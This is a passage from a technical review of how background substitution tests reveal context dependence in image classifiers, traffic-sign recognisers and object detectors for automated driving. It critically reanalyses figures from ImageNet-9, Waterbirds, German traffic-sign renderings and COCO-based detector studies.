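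The drawback is that the images look synthetic. Theodoridis and colleagues avoid CARLA for this reason, since the models they test learned from real images. *BodyBridge* (2026) gives some idea of how much appearance can matter. It added about 900 generated frames to a detector's training data in nine versions, with the same frames and boxes but different renderings of the road users. The most faithful version left AP about the same, and the less faithful ones lowered it by 0.010 to 0.039. These frames were used for training, so the results don't measure how much a synthetic pedestrian would distort a test.

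There is little research on this gap. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) found 109 studies on the realism of simulated scenarios and road users. Of these, 12 dealt with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and 11 dealt with roads and environments.

Changing the road itself is more complicated because a bump also moves the vehicle and its camera. If a rough road were just pasted into a video, the camera would still move as if the road were smooth. *TerrainForge* (2026) therefore applies each road edit to the scene's geometry, the vehicle's dynamics and the camera's motion together.

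### Editing with generative models

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step, guided by text or by a map of the scene. A driving world model predicts how a drive continues, and some of these models generate video. Either can draw a new background with matching light and no visible seam, but it may redraw the object as well. *DEAL-300K* (2025), a dataset of edited images, notes that diffusion edits made without a mask slightly alter every pixel. Pasting the original object back over the generated background, as Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did with their seals, restores the object but makes seams a problem again.

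Researchers measure how realistic these edits are separately from whether the original labels still hold. *AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) changed the weather and time of day in 3,048 images from Waymo's public driving dataset, guiding the generator with the segmentation, depth and edges of each original. It measured realism as the distance between the original and generated images in CLIP's feature space, where lower is better. Its main model scored 0.179, against 0.271 for an older method. It measured label preservation by running an object detector on both versions of each image and computing F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The main model reached only 0.107, against 0.079 for the older method. If precision and recall were equal, about one object in nine had a match.

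Some of those losses are real, since Noguchi shows a vehicle that vanishes or turns into something else. But a detector that misses cars in fog or darkness would also lower F1, even if the generator had preserved every car. F1 therefore combines the generator's errors with the detector weakness that a background test is meant to measure, and people would have to label a sample to separate the two. Noguchi also writes that F1 rises steadily with training, but his tables give 0.137 after 30,000 steps and 0.089 after 60,000 for the same type of model.

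Other measures cover only part of the label. *FrozenDrive* (2026) uses the overlap between true and generated lane markings, which checks the road's geometry but not whether a pedestrian is still there after the edit. *TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which alters one road user in roadside video, applies a stricter standard. It counts an edit as successful only if the starting scene, the route and behaviour, the interactions and all the untouched traffic are correct. The best generator succeeded in 55.0% of cases with full instructions and 23.3% without them. This all-or-nothing score is probably the most relevant one for a background test, which depends on everything else staying the same.

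Instructions alone don't guarantee that a scene stays fixed. The clips in *RISE* (2026) come from a video model that receives a real frame and a prompt to preserve the viewpoint, road geometry and background. A tester using such clips would still have to measure whether the model preserved them. Soroco and colleagues train their editor partly on blank instructions, for which the correct output is the input image. A useful check on any editor is to request no change and see whether the detector's output still changes.

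Researchers often measure realism by human vote. Users preferred *HorizonWeaver*'s images to those of the next-best editor by 46.4 percentage points. In *SceneCrafter* (2025), 9 of 11 participants chose its version of one time-of-day edit and 10 of 11 chose its version of another. These votes only compare editors, so the winning image may still contain errors that affect a detector. *SceneCrafter* also reports that a segmentation model behaved similarly on real and generated images, which is more relevant to testing.

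There is less evidence about edits around pedestrians. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) removes, replaces and inserts vehicles in 30 Waymo scenes, chosen partly because they contained few pedestrians.

### Telling background dependence from editing damage

Suppose a detector finds 92% of a set of pedestrians in the original photographs and 71% after a background swap. Some of that 21-point drop may come from the editing. Two controls help to divide it up, shown here with invented figures:

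| Image | Pedestrians found |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92% |
| Repasted onto its own background | 90% |
| Pasted onto another background of the usual type | 85% |
| Pasted onto an unusual background | 71% |

Cutting and blending account for 2 points of the drop. Switching to a different photograph of the usual kind accounts for another 5, partly because its light and perspective don't quite match. The remaining 14 points come from changing the type of background. Xiao and colleagues use the same-class swap as a control in ImageNet-9, their image-classification benchmark, and call the difference between the last two rows the background gap.

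Repasting tests nothing if the tester pastes the object over the untouched original, because F and B are then identical and the blending formula returns the original pixels for any mask. The tester has to erase the object and fill the hole first, then paste the object back with the same brightness correction and blur as in the other composites.

The same-class swap also has a weakness, because unusual backgrounds may differ from usual ones in ways unrelated to familiarity. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues pasted the seals from 44 photographs into 15 generated settings. The detector lost the seals in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%), but the rate was 31.8% on beaches, 18.2% among rocks, and almost zero in offices and cities. Seals are much more unusual in offices than on beaches, so camouflage against sand and rock probably explains the losses better than unfamiliarity does. To rule out such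 effects, a tester should match the usual and unusual backgrounds for brightness, contrast and texture around the object.

Trying several blending methods shows whether a result depends on one of them. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated their natural-background test with five versions of their pipeline, from raw copy-and-paste to heavy smoothing, using 1,079 objects on 30 backgrounds each. The size of the losses varied, but the pattern across association scores stayed the same. This suggests that seams around the pasted objects don't explain the pattern. Faults shared by all five versions still could, since none of the blending stages adds a shadow or corrects the perspective.

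It also helps to compare the composites with each other, because they were all edited in the same way. In another analysis by Zlotnikov and colleagues, the share of objects for which the detectors proposed at least one well-placed box fell by 22.5% on the most mismatched backgrounds, but by only 3.6% on those with middling scores. Any damage from the editing itself was therefore probably small, unless the new backgrounds were also easier in some way that offset it.

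People can judge whether an object is still recognisable. If they also miss the woman on the shoulder, the composite is too poor to be evidence against the detector. A second detector can't replace human viewers, because it might miss her too. Theodoridis and colleagues could use a detector for this check because they were testing braking. An off-the-shelf detector found their inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so the objects were clearly visible even when the driving models failed to react.

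The last comparison is with unedited images. Theodoridis and colleagues also gave three of the models 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the data on the test vehicle's own motion. None of the models produced a safe plan when contact was a second or less away, so editing damage isn't needed to explain their failures with inserted cars. For background tests, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for their pattern in unaltered COCO images, and edited fog or rain can be compared with real fog or rain. But there are few real photographs of an object against a rare background, and they show different objects from the ordinary photographs. They can therefore support the direction of an effect, but they measure its size less precisely than a matched pair of composites.

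## Tests on image classifiers and traffic-sign recognition

To test a classifier with background substitution, researchers only have to count its correct labels before and after swapping the backgrounds. They usually start with ImageNet-9 and still score new models on it.

### The eight image sets of ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built the benchmark from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train most image classifiers. They merged 370 of its fine-grained classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then made eight versions of these photographs, which differ in what happens to the object and background. The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on the unaltered images.

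| Image set | Object | Background | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 86.0% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class | 73.8% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 63.2% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | 53.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class on the list | 48.8% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 42.2% |
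| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 40.5% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 32.9% |

The background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand, is 20.2 points here. Accuracy drops another 12.2 points from Original to Mixed-Same, probably mostly because of rough cut-outs and other side effects of the editing. The gap may be slightly too small, since about one random background in nine should come from the object's own class by chance. Accuracy is another 5 points lower on Mixed-Next, where the background never comes from the object's own class.

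Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information. Networks trained only on images without the object labelled 42 to 49% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy comes from the object, because the size of the covered rectangle gives a clue to what was there. A network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

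Networks trained on full ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 for networks trained on a smaller set with only the nine classes. ResNet-50, which was trained both ways, had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original photographs after full ImageNet training and 96.3% after training on the nine classes, but its gap was 6.0 points in the first case and 14.3 in the second. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain it by the number of training images and by how finely the classes were divided. Neither explained much of it, and the researchers left the question open.

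More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, although they also got better at guessing the class from the background alone. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in 32 ImageNet networks. When they covered the object with a white patch, a small ResNet-18 still named the right class in 0.9% of images and a larger ResNeXt-101 in 5.9%. These figures are low because the networks had to choose among 1,000 classes and had trained on whole photographs. The larger networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced its background with plain white or a texture. A network's ability to guess from the background is therefore not a reliable measure of how badly an unfamiliar background will mislead it.

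### Average backgrounds and the worst ones

Xiao and colleagues also searched a large pool of backgrounds for ones that would make a network report the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. This figure is not directly comparable to the gap of 6 to 22 points, because it counts an object if any background in the pool succeeds, while the gap is a difference in average accuracy over one draw of backgrounds.

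The share of misclassified objects rises as more backgrounds are tried. The most misleading insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. When every insect background was tried, the share rose to 67%. Adding the backgrounds of the other classes brought the overall share of misclassified objects to 87.5%. Trying many backgrounds can produce a high share even if each one rarely causes an error. If each background caused an error 1% of the time, independently of the others, 200 attempts would find a failure for 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87% of objects.

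A worst-case figure therefore means little without the number of backgrounds tried. It is useful for finding failures to investigate, but vehicles don't encounter backgrounds selected to make the classifier fail. Estimating how often a classifier will fail on the road requires an average weighted by how often vehicles encounter each background. ImageNet-9 doesn't provide those weights either, since it samples its nine classes equally often.

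Searching for the hardest case in a set of photographs overstates its difficulty, because that case is partly hard by chance. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut out eight kinds of object, pasted them onto eight kinds of background, and searched all 40,320 ways of giving each object its own background. To account for chance, Li chose the hardest pairing using 20 ImageNet classifiers and one set of photographs, then tested it on 20 other classifiers and new photographs. In the test, accuracy was 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the chosen pairing.

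That 6.6-point drop is an average over only 14 of the 20 test classifiers. Li excluded the other six because pasting objects back onto their original photographs changed these classifiers' accuracy by more than one percentage point. Much of the drop came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those four labels, the remaining drop was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion.

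Familiar backgrounds sometimes lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar ones, as in the seal experiment, where beaches caused more misses than offices. Accuracy on cars was 21 points lower in front of concrete walls, where cars often stand, than on plain grey, but only 9 points lower on the sea. None of the eight backgrounds was a road, so Li's figures don't measure how much asphalt improves accuracy on cars.

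### Newer vision models

Many current systems start with an encoder, a network trained on a very large image collection to turn any image into a list of features, and developers then train a small classifier on those features. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests three encoders of the same size this way, all trained on the same captioned images. Accuracy was lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original ImageNet-9 photographs by 17.2 points for the paper's own method, 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE. The paper reports its method as the most robust.

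Subtracting the losses on Mixed-Same changes the order, leaving background gaps of 11.1 points for SigLIP, 11.3 for LeVLJEPA and 12.1 for InfoNCE. LeVLJEPA loses its lead over SigLIP because that lead came from coping better with the pasting. These gaps are no smaller than many from 2020, so training on large collections of captioned images has not removed the problem.

Training on images alone has not solved the problem either. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports larger gaps for DINOv2, a popular encoder trained without labels, than for ordinary networks trained on ImageNet with modern recipes. The paper's own model, iFAM, had the smallest gap in the comparison, at 2.4 points. It finds the object's region in a first stage and hides the rest of the image from the second. The masking has to happen early. On a separate test using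 birds with changed backgrounds, models that applied a mask only at the end levelled off at about 76%, even with a perfect mask, while iFAM reached 86.2%.

Roder and Schweighofer tested large general-purpose models without extra training on Waterbirds, a benchmark of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model classifies worst. CLIP scored 31.5% on this measure, and the segmentation model SAM3 scored 38.0%. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background, but did much worse otherwise. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP was biased towards wrong answers in its worst group. The background may have caused this, but so could a tendency to call most birds "landbird". On a test with dog breeds in six kinds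 of landscape, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 80 and 92%, so its weakness on Waterbirds doesn't extend to every test of this kind.

### Traffic signs in town and country

ImageNet-9 has a vehicle class but does not cover traffic. The closest equivalent for driving is *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025), from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB in Karlsruhe. It uses rendered German traffic signs instead of signs cut out of photographs. Rendering avoids seams between sign and background and gives complete control over which sign appears in which setting.

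The researchers used the German traffic code to decide whether each of 82 sign classes would usually stand in a town (such as warnings about children), in the countryside (such as wildlife warnings) or in both. Signs appear in their usual kind of setting in the *correlated* datasets and in a randomly chosen one in the *uncorrelated* datasets. The researchers rendered both types at three levels of camera variation, from a frontal view to strongly tilted and turned views, producing six datasets, each with 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images.

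They then trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of the newer ConvNeXt, three times each with different random starting weights. For each network and level of camera variation, they scored all four combinations of correlated or uncorrelated training and testing, both at the network's best stage of training and at the end. This gives 18 comparisons from nine separate set-ups. In 16 of the comparisons, the worst of the four scores came from correlated training and uncorrelated testing, where a learned link between sign and setting hurts performance. The two exceptions were the two stages of a single set-up, the ResNet-50 with strong camera variation.

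The differences are tiny, however. These are the final scores of the smaller ConvNeXt on frontal views:

| Trained on | Tested on usual settings | Tested on random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 99.86% | 99.75% |
| Random settings | 99.85% | 99.80% |

The drop of 0.11 percentage points in the first row is the largest in the study. In a test of 49,200 images, it adds about 54 mistakes to the original 69 or so. This can be accurately reported as either a loss of a tenth of a percentage point or an increase of nearly 80% in errors.

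The network in the second row trained on random settings, so it had no link between sign and setting to learn. It still scored 0.05 points lower on random settings, so that test set must be slightly harder. Subtracting this difference from the one in the first row leaves 0.06 points as the effect of the learned link. The same subtraction on the other published scores gives a positive result in all 18 comparisons, including the two exceptions, with values from 0.04 to 0.11 points. Repeated training runs vary by up to about 0.04 points, so no single value is reliable, but the agreement across set-ups makes a small real effect likely.

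Scores this close to 100% can hide how much backgrounds matter for signs, because the task is so easy that changing the background can't lower accuracy much (a ceiling effect). In the sum of log-odds from the first section, replacing asphalt with grass lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 3.4. Suppose a strange background lowers them by the same amount for a sign. For a sharp, close sign with log-odds of 8, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9997 to 0.990, and the network still gets it right. For a blurred sign with log-odds of 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.08.

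The study offers weak evidence for this. Strong camera variation lowers accuracy to about 99.3%, and the two ConvNeXt networks then show effects of 0.07 to 0.11 points, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 on the easier views. ResNet-50 doesn't follow this pattern. Rain, snow, fog and heavier occlusion would lower accuracy further, but Sielemann and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Background or light

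The rendering program surrounds each sign with an environment map, a panoramic photograph that supplies both the background and the light falling on the sign. Changing the map to vary the background therefore also changes the lighting, which alters the sign's own pixels.

The urban and rural maps differ in lighting. Sielemann and colleagues chose 70 of each and tried to balance them, but too few rural night scenes were available. Thirteen of the urban maps show night, compared with four of the rural ones, and 13 urban maps have artificial light, compared with one rural map. A network could therefore learn from the sign's surface alone, without using any background pixels, that a sign lit by street lamps is probably urban.

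Artificial light is a big enough confound to account for the accuracy differences on its own. It appears in only 14 of the 140 maps, so it can't be the main difference between town and country. But those 14 maps correspond to several thousand of the 49,200 images, and the accuracy differences amount to only a few dozen. The subtraction above doesn't remove the confound, because a network could learn the link between sign and light only from the correlated data.

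One could separate the effect of the background from that of the light by rendering each sign with the light of one map and pasting it in front of another, or by repeating the comparison with daytime maps only. Until someone does, the accuracy results measure dependence on the whole setting, including the light. The researchers' second experiment gives some reason to think that the visible background plays a part.

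### Saliency maps as evidence

That experiment used saliency maps, which score how much each region of an image contributed to the network's output. Engineers often take a map that highlights the object as a sign that the classifier is sound, and one that highlights the background as a sign that it has learned a spurious correlation. Sielemann and colleagues tested whether this interpretation is correct.

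They used Kernel SHAP and GradCAM. Kernel SHAP divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 squares, blanks out many combinations of squares and estimates how much each square adds to the score. GradCAM uses gradients to find which positions in the network's feature maps support the answer. From each resulting attribution map, they computed a pixel ratio, the share of the positive contributions that falls on the sign. A ratio of 1 would mean that the background made no positive contribution.

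With Kernel SHAP, correlated training lowered the ratio in eight of nine set-ups, by 0.005 to 0.026. For the larger ConvNeXt on frontal views, it fell from 0.659 to 0.633. Networks that could benefit from the background relied on it a little more, and lighting on the sign's surface would not obviously explain this.

Saliency ratios still fail as a health check, because the networks with lower ratios were not less accurate. When the test showed signs in their usual settings, training with correlated backgrounds gave higher accuracy every time, though only by a few hundredths of a point. Similarly, among the architectures, ResNet-50 had the highest Kernel SHAP ratios, at about 0.74, but the lowest accuracy by a small margin. Attention to a background cue is a defect only if the cue is unreliable where the vehicle drives, and a saliency map can't show whether it will be.

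Other things lower the ratio too. When the researchers trained networks on signs of a single shape, it rose by 0.03 to 0.08, more than the correlation between sign and setting had changed it. They suggest that a network has to compare a sign's edge with what lies behind it to tell a triangle from a circle, and can skip this step when all the signs have the same shape. The single-shape networks also had 25 classes to separate instead of 82, so shape may not be the whole reason. Still, some of what looks like reliance on the background may be a sensible way of finding the sign's outline.

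The two methods also disagree about the larger ConvNeXt on frontal views. After correlated training, Kernel SHAP found more attention to the background, while GradCAM found less (its ratio rose from 0.547 to 0.587).

Vision transformers exchange information between all parts of an image, so the features stored at a background position can describe the object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that such networks predicted the object's class in background regions for about 90% of ordinary images. This rate fell steeply when the researchers covered the object, which means that the evidence had come from the object. A map drawn from internal positions, such as GradCAM's, could therefore highlight the background even when the network recognises objects by their own appearance.

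*DECAF* (You, 2026) raises a more basic objection to methods that measure how strongly a model reacts to a change, which is that equally strong reactions can reflect different behaviour. Its test gradually reveals two images with the same object and different backgrounds, starting from blank, and records the difference between the model's two scores at each step. That difference can agree with the final one, oppose it, or appear along the way and vanish once both images are complete. Among ImageNet-9 cases matched for the size of the reaction, size alone identified the model's actual behaviour 35.0% of the time, about chance for three options. Splitting the reaction into these three parts identified it 96.4% of the time.

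The split compares every stage with the difference between the two finished images, which results from a background swap. You's success rate therefore supports doing the swap, at least where a second background is available. Saliency maps remain useful for deciding what to swap. If a map of a missed sign highlights the guardrail below it, the next step is to remove the guardrail and see whether the answer changes.

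### Training on substituted backgrounds

The swapped images can also serve as training data. If every object appears against every kind of background, the background no longer predicts the class and training has no reason to favour it. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of their image sets, and three of these networks show the effect and its price:

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
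|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

Training on Mixed-Rand removes the gap entirely, but accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by 12.7 points. Most of this loss seems to come from training on crude composites and testing on real photographs. Mixed-Same images (middle row) are also composites, but their backgrounds match the class, and training on them lowers accuracy by 10.9 points. Breaking the link between object and background adds only about 1.8 points to the loss.

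If so, mixing in real photographs should recover most of the loss. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this with much less training in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They kept the earlier layers of an ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. They trained it on a mixture of original and Mixed-Rand images. Accuracy on swapped backgrounds improved significantly, with a small drop on the original photographs.

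The method works because a network that relies on the background has usually learned the object as well. On Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird in the wrong habitat. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without those 240 images. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they placed the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background. They also found that the network's scores for a whole image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The separate foreground and background terms of the first section therefore describe a real network fairly well in this simple two-class case.

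Training a new last layer raised accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds combination of bird and background by 18 points, from 74.9% with normal training to 92.9%. Mean accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell by 3.9 points, from 98.1% to 94.2%. This weighted mean is the better guide to performance on typical images.

Last-layer retraining needs examples that break the usual pairing of object and background, and for rare road scenes there may be none. Roder and Schweighofer removed all such examples from the Waterbirds training data and repeated the comparison. The worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining fell to 15.1%, below the 33.4% of ordinary training. Their own method, AutoBackSwap, which creates the missing examples by cutting and pasting, scored 92.2%.

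They also made a vehicle benchmark with generated images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. Each type of vehicle appears in two kinds of scene during training and in the other two during testing. Accuracy was 37.9% with ordinary training and 95.3% with AutoBackSwap. Stronger versions of the usual image distortions, such as blending two training images or shifting colours, did worse than ordinary training, at 11.8%. The benchmark is harsher than real traffic, however, because a real dataset would contain a few sedans outside the city.

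It is still unclear how AutoBackSwap affects accuracy on ordinary images. Roder and Schweighofer don't weight their accuracy figures by how common each pairing of object and background is in the training data, so unusual pairings count for much more than they would on the road. By this unweighted measure, AutoBackSwap scored 95.0% on the full Waterbirds data and ordinary training scored 93.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues' weighted mean for ordinary training was 98.1%, although its worst-group accuracy was the same 74.9% in both sets of results. AutoBackSwap could therefore be a few points less accurate than ordinary training on typical images without this being visible in the published average.

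The uncorrelated traffic-sign training sets of Sielemann and colleagues amount to the same remedy, without the damage from cutting and pasting. Compared with correlated training, training on signs in random settings lowered the networks' scores by at most 0.04 points on signs in their usual places and raised them by 0.01 to 0.08 points on signs elsewhere. Scores near the maximum compress the loss as much as the gain, so neither figure can be applied to small, dirty or half-hidden signs.

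## Tests on object detectors and segmentation models

A classifier has to give every image a label, so a misleading background can only make the label wrong. A detector must also decide whether an object is present, so in unfamiliar surroundings it may miss an object and output no box.

### How a detector loses an object

*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes how YOLO, a family of fast detectors, scores possible objects. YOLO divides the image into a grid and considers several possible boxes in each cell. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and gives each cell a probability for every class, assuming that there is an object. It multiplies the two to get the final score. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a car probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. If a strange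 background lowers the objectness to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16 and a threshold of 0.25 removes the box, even though the car probability is still 0.8.

Training pushes a detector's objectness score towards one on labelled objects and towards zero everywhere else. If the training images contain a lot of grass but hardly any cars on it, the network learns to give grassy areas low scores. Many newer detectors have no separate objectness score, but low scores for every class have the same effect.

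Pixels far from an object can affect its score because these detectors process the whole image in one pass. An older design, R-CNN, ran its network separately on each candidate region, which kept most of the scene out of the decision but was slow and less accurate. Saha and colleagues tried to limit how much of the image YOLOv2 used for each detection by shrinking the filters in its later layers, but its mAP on ordinary images became poor. They also showed that a specially designed patch in the corner of an image can stop the detector from finding objects elsewhere in it.

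### The ContextShift results

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors trained on COCO. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, while YOLO26M predicts all its boxes in one pass. The other three, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE, are transformers. In the main test, the researchers took 1,079 photographs, each with one labelled object from one of 30 classes, and pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds ordered by association score. They counted an object as missed if no correct box had a confidence of at least 0.25.

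These are the average changes from the original photographs:

| Detector | AP | Missed detections | False alarms | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | −19% | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | −13% | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | −11% | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | −22% | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26M | −7% | +159% | −48% | −36% |

Misses rise far more than AP falls, which is why Zlotnikov and colleagues warn against relying on AP. Some of the difference arises because misses are rare to begin with. If Faster R-CNN missed 5% of the objects in the original photographs, a 227% rise would bring that to about 16%, and the share of objects it found would fall from 95% to 84%. That is a relative loss of 12%, close to the 11% loss in AP.

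A second version of the test used all 4,952 labelled photographs, most of them with several objects, and scored one randomly chosen object in each. Misses rose by only 24 to 72%, but AP fell by 8 to 25%. Deformable DETR's misses rose less than in the first version (27% instead of 90%), but its AP fell more (25% instead of 19%). It probably missed more of these objects in the original photographs, so the same number of extra misses was a smaller percentage increase.

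The last two columns of the table are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers kept only backgrounds without detectable objects, so the new scenes contained little for a detector to report, correctly or incorrectly. False alarms and total predictions would probably have fallen even for a detector that ignored context, but this problem doesn't affect the rise in misses.

Its size depends on how the researchers choose and weight the backgrounds, though. They average over the range of association scores, so equally long parts of the range count equally, no matter how many composites each contains. In their analysis of candidate boxes, described below, the highest-scoring fifth of the composites covers 61% of the range. If the main test has a similar spread, its averages mostly describe backgrounds that are typical for the object.

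Zlotnikov and colleagues also repeated the test with two other ways of sorting the backgrounds. One compared the spelling of the object's and scene's names, which is effectively random, and misses rose by 40 to 126%. The other used the raw frequency with which object and scene occur together in COCO captions. Misses then changed by −15% to +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. The researchers say both results confirm that detections disappear however association is measured. Total predictions did fall by 32 to 43% in both tests, but misses did not consistently rise.

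COCO is also not a driving dataset. The 30 classes include people, bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses, trucks and traffic lights, as well as giraffes, sinks and laptops, and Zlotnikov and colleagues don't break the results down by class. Photographers usually point the camera at their subject, whereas a vehicle's camera records whatever is ahead, often at a distance. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025) has a more relevant result. Random backgrounds behind Cityscapes road users lowered a standard detector's mAP@50 from 65.4 to 43.1.

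### No box, or a box with low confidence?

If a strange background only lowered the detector's confidence, engineers could recover the lost objects by lowering the threshold, at the price of more false alarms. To find out, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked at candidates, meaning boxes that overlap the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and have a confidence of at least 0.01. They measured how many objects still had a candidate after the swap, and how the confidence changed for objects that had one both before and after:

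| Association score | Objects with a candidate | Confidence of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

On the most unusual backgrounds, more than a fifth of the candidates disappeared, while the remaining ones lost little confidence. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result, because an object whose best score falls from 0.60 to 0.005 counts as a lost candidate and drops out of the confidence average. But Zlotnikov and colleagues also plotted the best score for every object, and most of the lost objects' scores fell to zero, with few ending at low values. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the lost objects.

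The pattern was different with artificial backgrounds. Candidates fell by 2.8% and confidence by 3.0% when the background was a plain colour, and by 8.4% and 6.3% when it was blurry random noise. A lower threshold might therefore help more with some kinds of background than with others.

### Why the middle of the scale did best

The losses in the table are smallest on moderately typical backgrounds, although one would expect a detector that uses context to do best on the most typical ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in 36,335 objects in unedited COCO photographs. The detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects in the lowest fifth of association scores than in the middle fifth, and 8 to 23% more in the highest fifth than in the middle.

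They explain each end separately. An unusual background provides few cues that an object is present. The detector associates a very typical background with particular lighting, size and placement, which a pasted object may not match. The second explanation can't account for the unedited photographs, where the lighting, size and placement are real.

The comparison of those photographs doesn't hold object size or crowding constant, so either could produce the pattern without any effect of the background. Scenes strongly associated with a class often contain many examples of it, such as books on a shelf or parked cars on a street, and these tend to be small and partly hidden. An object in an unlikely scene may have been photographed by accident, like a car far behind the cow that the photographer wanted.

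The composites avoid most of this because each object appears on many backgrounds, but they have other problems. Classes that appear almost everywhere, such as people, rarely reach very high scores, so the top of the scale probably contains a different mix of classes from the middle. The filter for empty backgrounds may also distort the top of the scale, because a street photograph in which no detector finds a car or a person is unusual, perhaps dark or blurred. Typical backgrounds can also camouflage an object, as sand did the seals.

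Here too, the results depend on how association is measured. When the researchers sorted backgrounds by raw frequency, AP rose and then levelled off, without falling for the most frequent backgrounds. The losses on unusual backgrounds are much better supported than the losses on typical ones, because they appear with both measures and in the unedited photographs. Plotting the results separately for each class, with size held constant, would help to settle whether AP falls on the most typical backgrounds.

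A solid-colour background contains no helpful cues, yet it raised misses by an average of only 13%, and YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects than before. Swapping in natural backgrounds raised misses by an average of 46% in the version of the test with several objects per photograph. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the first counts all objects and the second counts one per photograph. Still, if the losses at the bottom came mainly from missing helpful cues, a solid colour should have done at least as much damage as a natural scene. Natural scenes may instead provide evidence against the object, as grass did against cars in the log-odds example, or they may contain more distracting texture.

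### Training on altered images

Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 altered ones. They trained eight versions of the model, each with one type of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds, rotated objects or plain colours. On 990 ordinary photographs set aside for testing, all eight did better than a baseline trained without altered images, with AP 1.1 to 2.7 points higher and 9 to 22% fewer misses.

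This is encouraging, because training classifiers only on swapped backgrounds had made them worse on ordinary photographs. But the evidence is weak. The baseline missed about 122 of the 990 objects, and the version trained on swapped backgrounds missed about 100. The researchers trained each version once and compared all eight with the same baseline, so an unusually poor baseline run could have made every version look better. They also did not train a version with 11,000 extra unaltered images, which would have shown how much of the gain came from additional training.

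AP and misses per photograph add up to exactly 1 for all eight versions and the baseline, so they appear to be the same measurement, and neither reflects false alarms. The version trained on swapped backgrounds found 22 more objects than the baseline but reported 36% more boxes. The baseline must have reported at least 868 boxes to find its 868 objects, so 36% means at least 313 extra boxes. The other 291 or more could be correct detections of other objects, duplicates or false alarms. The published results don't separate these, which matters because a vehicle might brake for a false alarm.

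On images with swapped backgrounds, the baseline kept 34.6% of its ordinary AP, and training on such images raised this to only 38.5%. The standard YOLO26M had kept 93% of its AP in the main test, and Zlotnikov and colleagues don't explain why the retrained baseline did so much worse.

They also report that training on swapped backgrounds made the model more robust to other alterations, by 11.3 points. But that figure compares the new version's average over four alterations with the baseline's average over those four plus swapped backgrounds, which is by far the hardest. Over the same four alterations, the baseline averages 87.2% and the new version 88.0%, a gain of about 0.8 points.

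### Segmentation models

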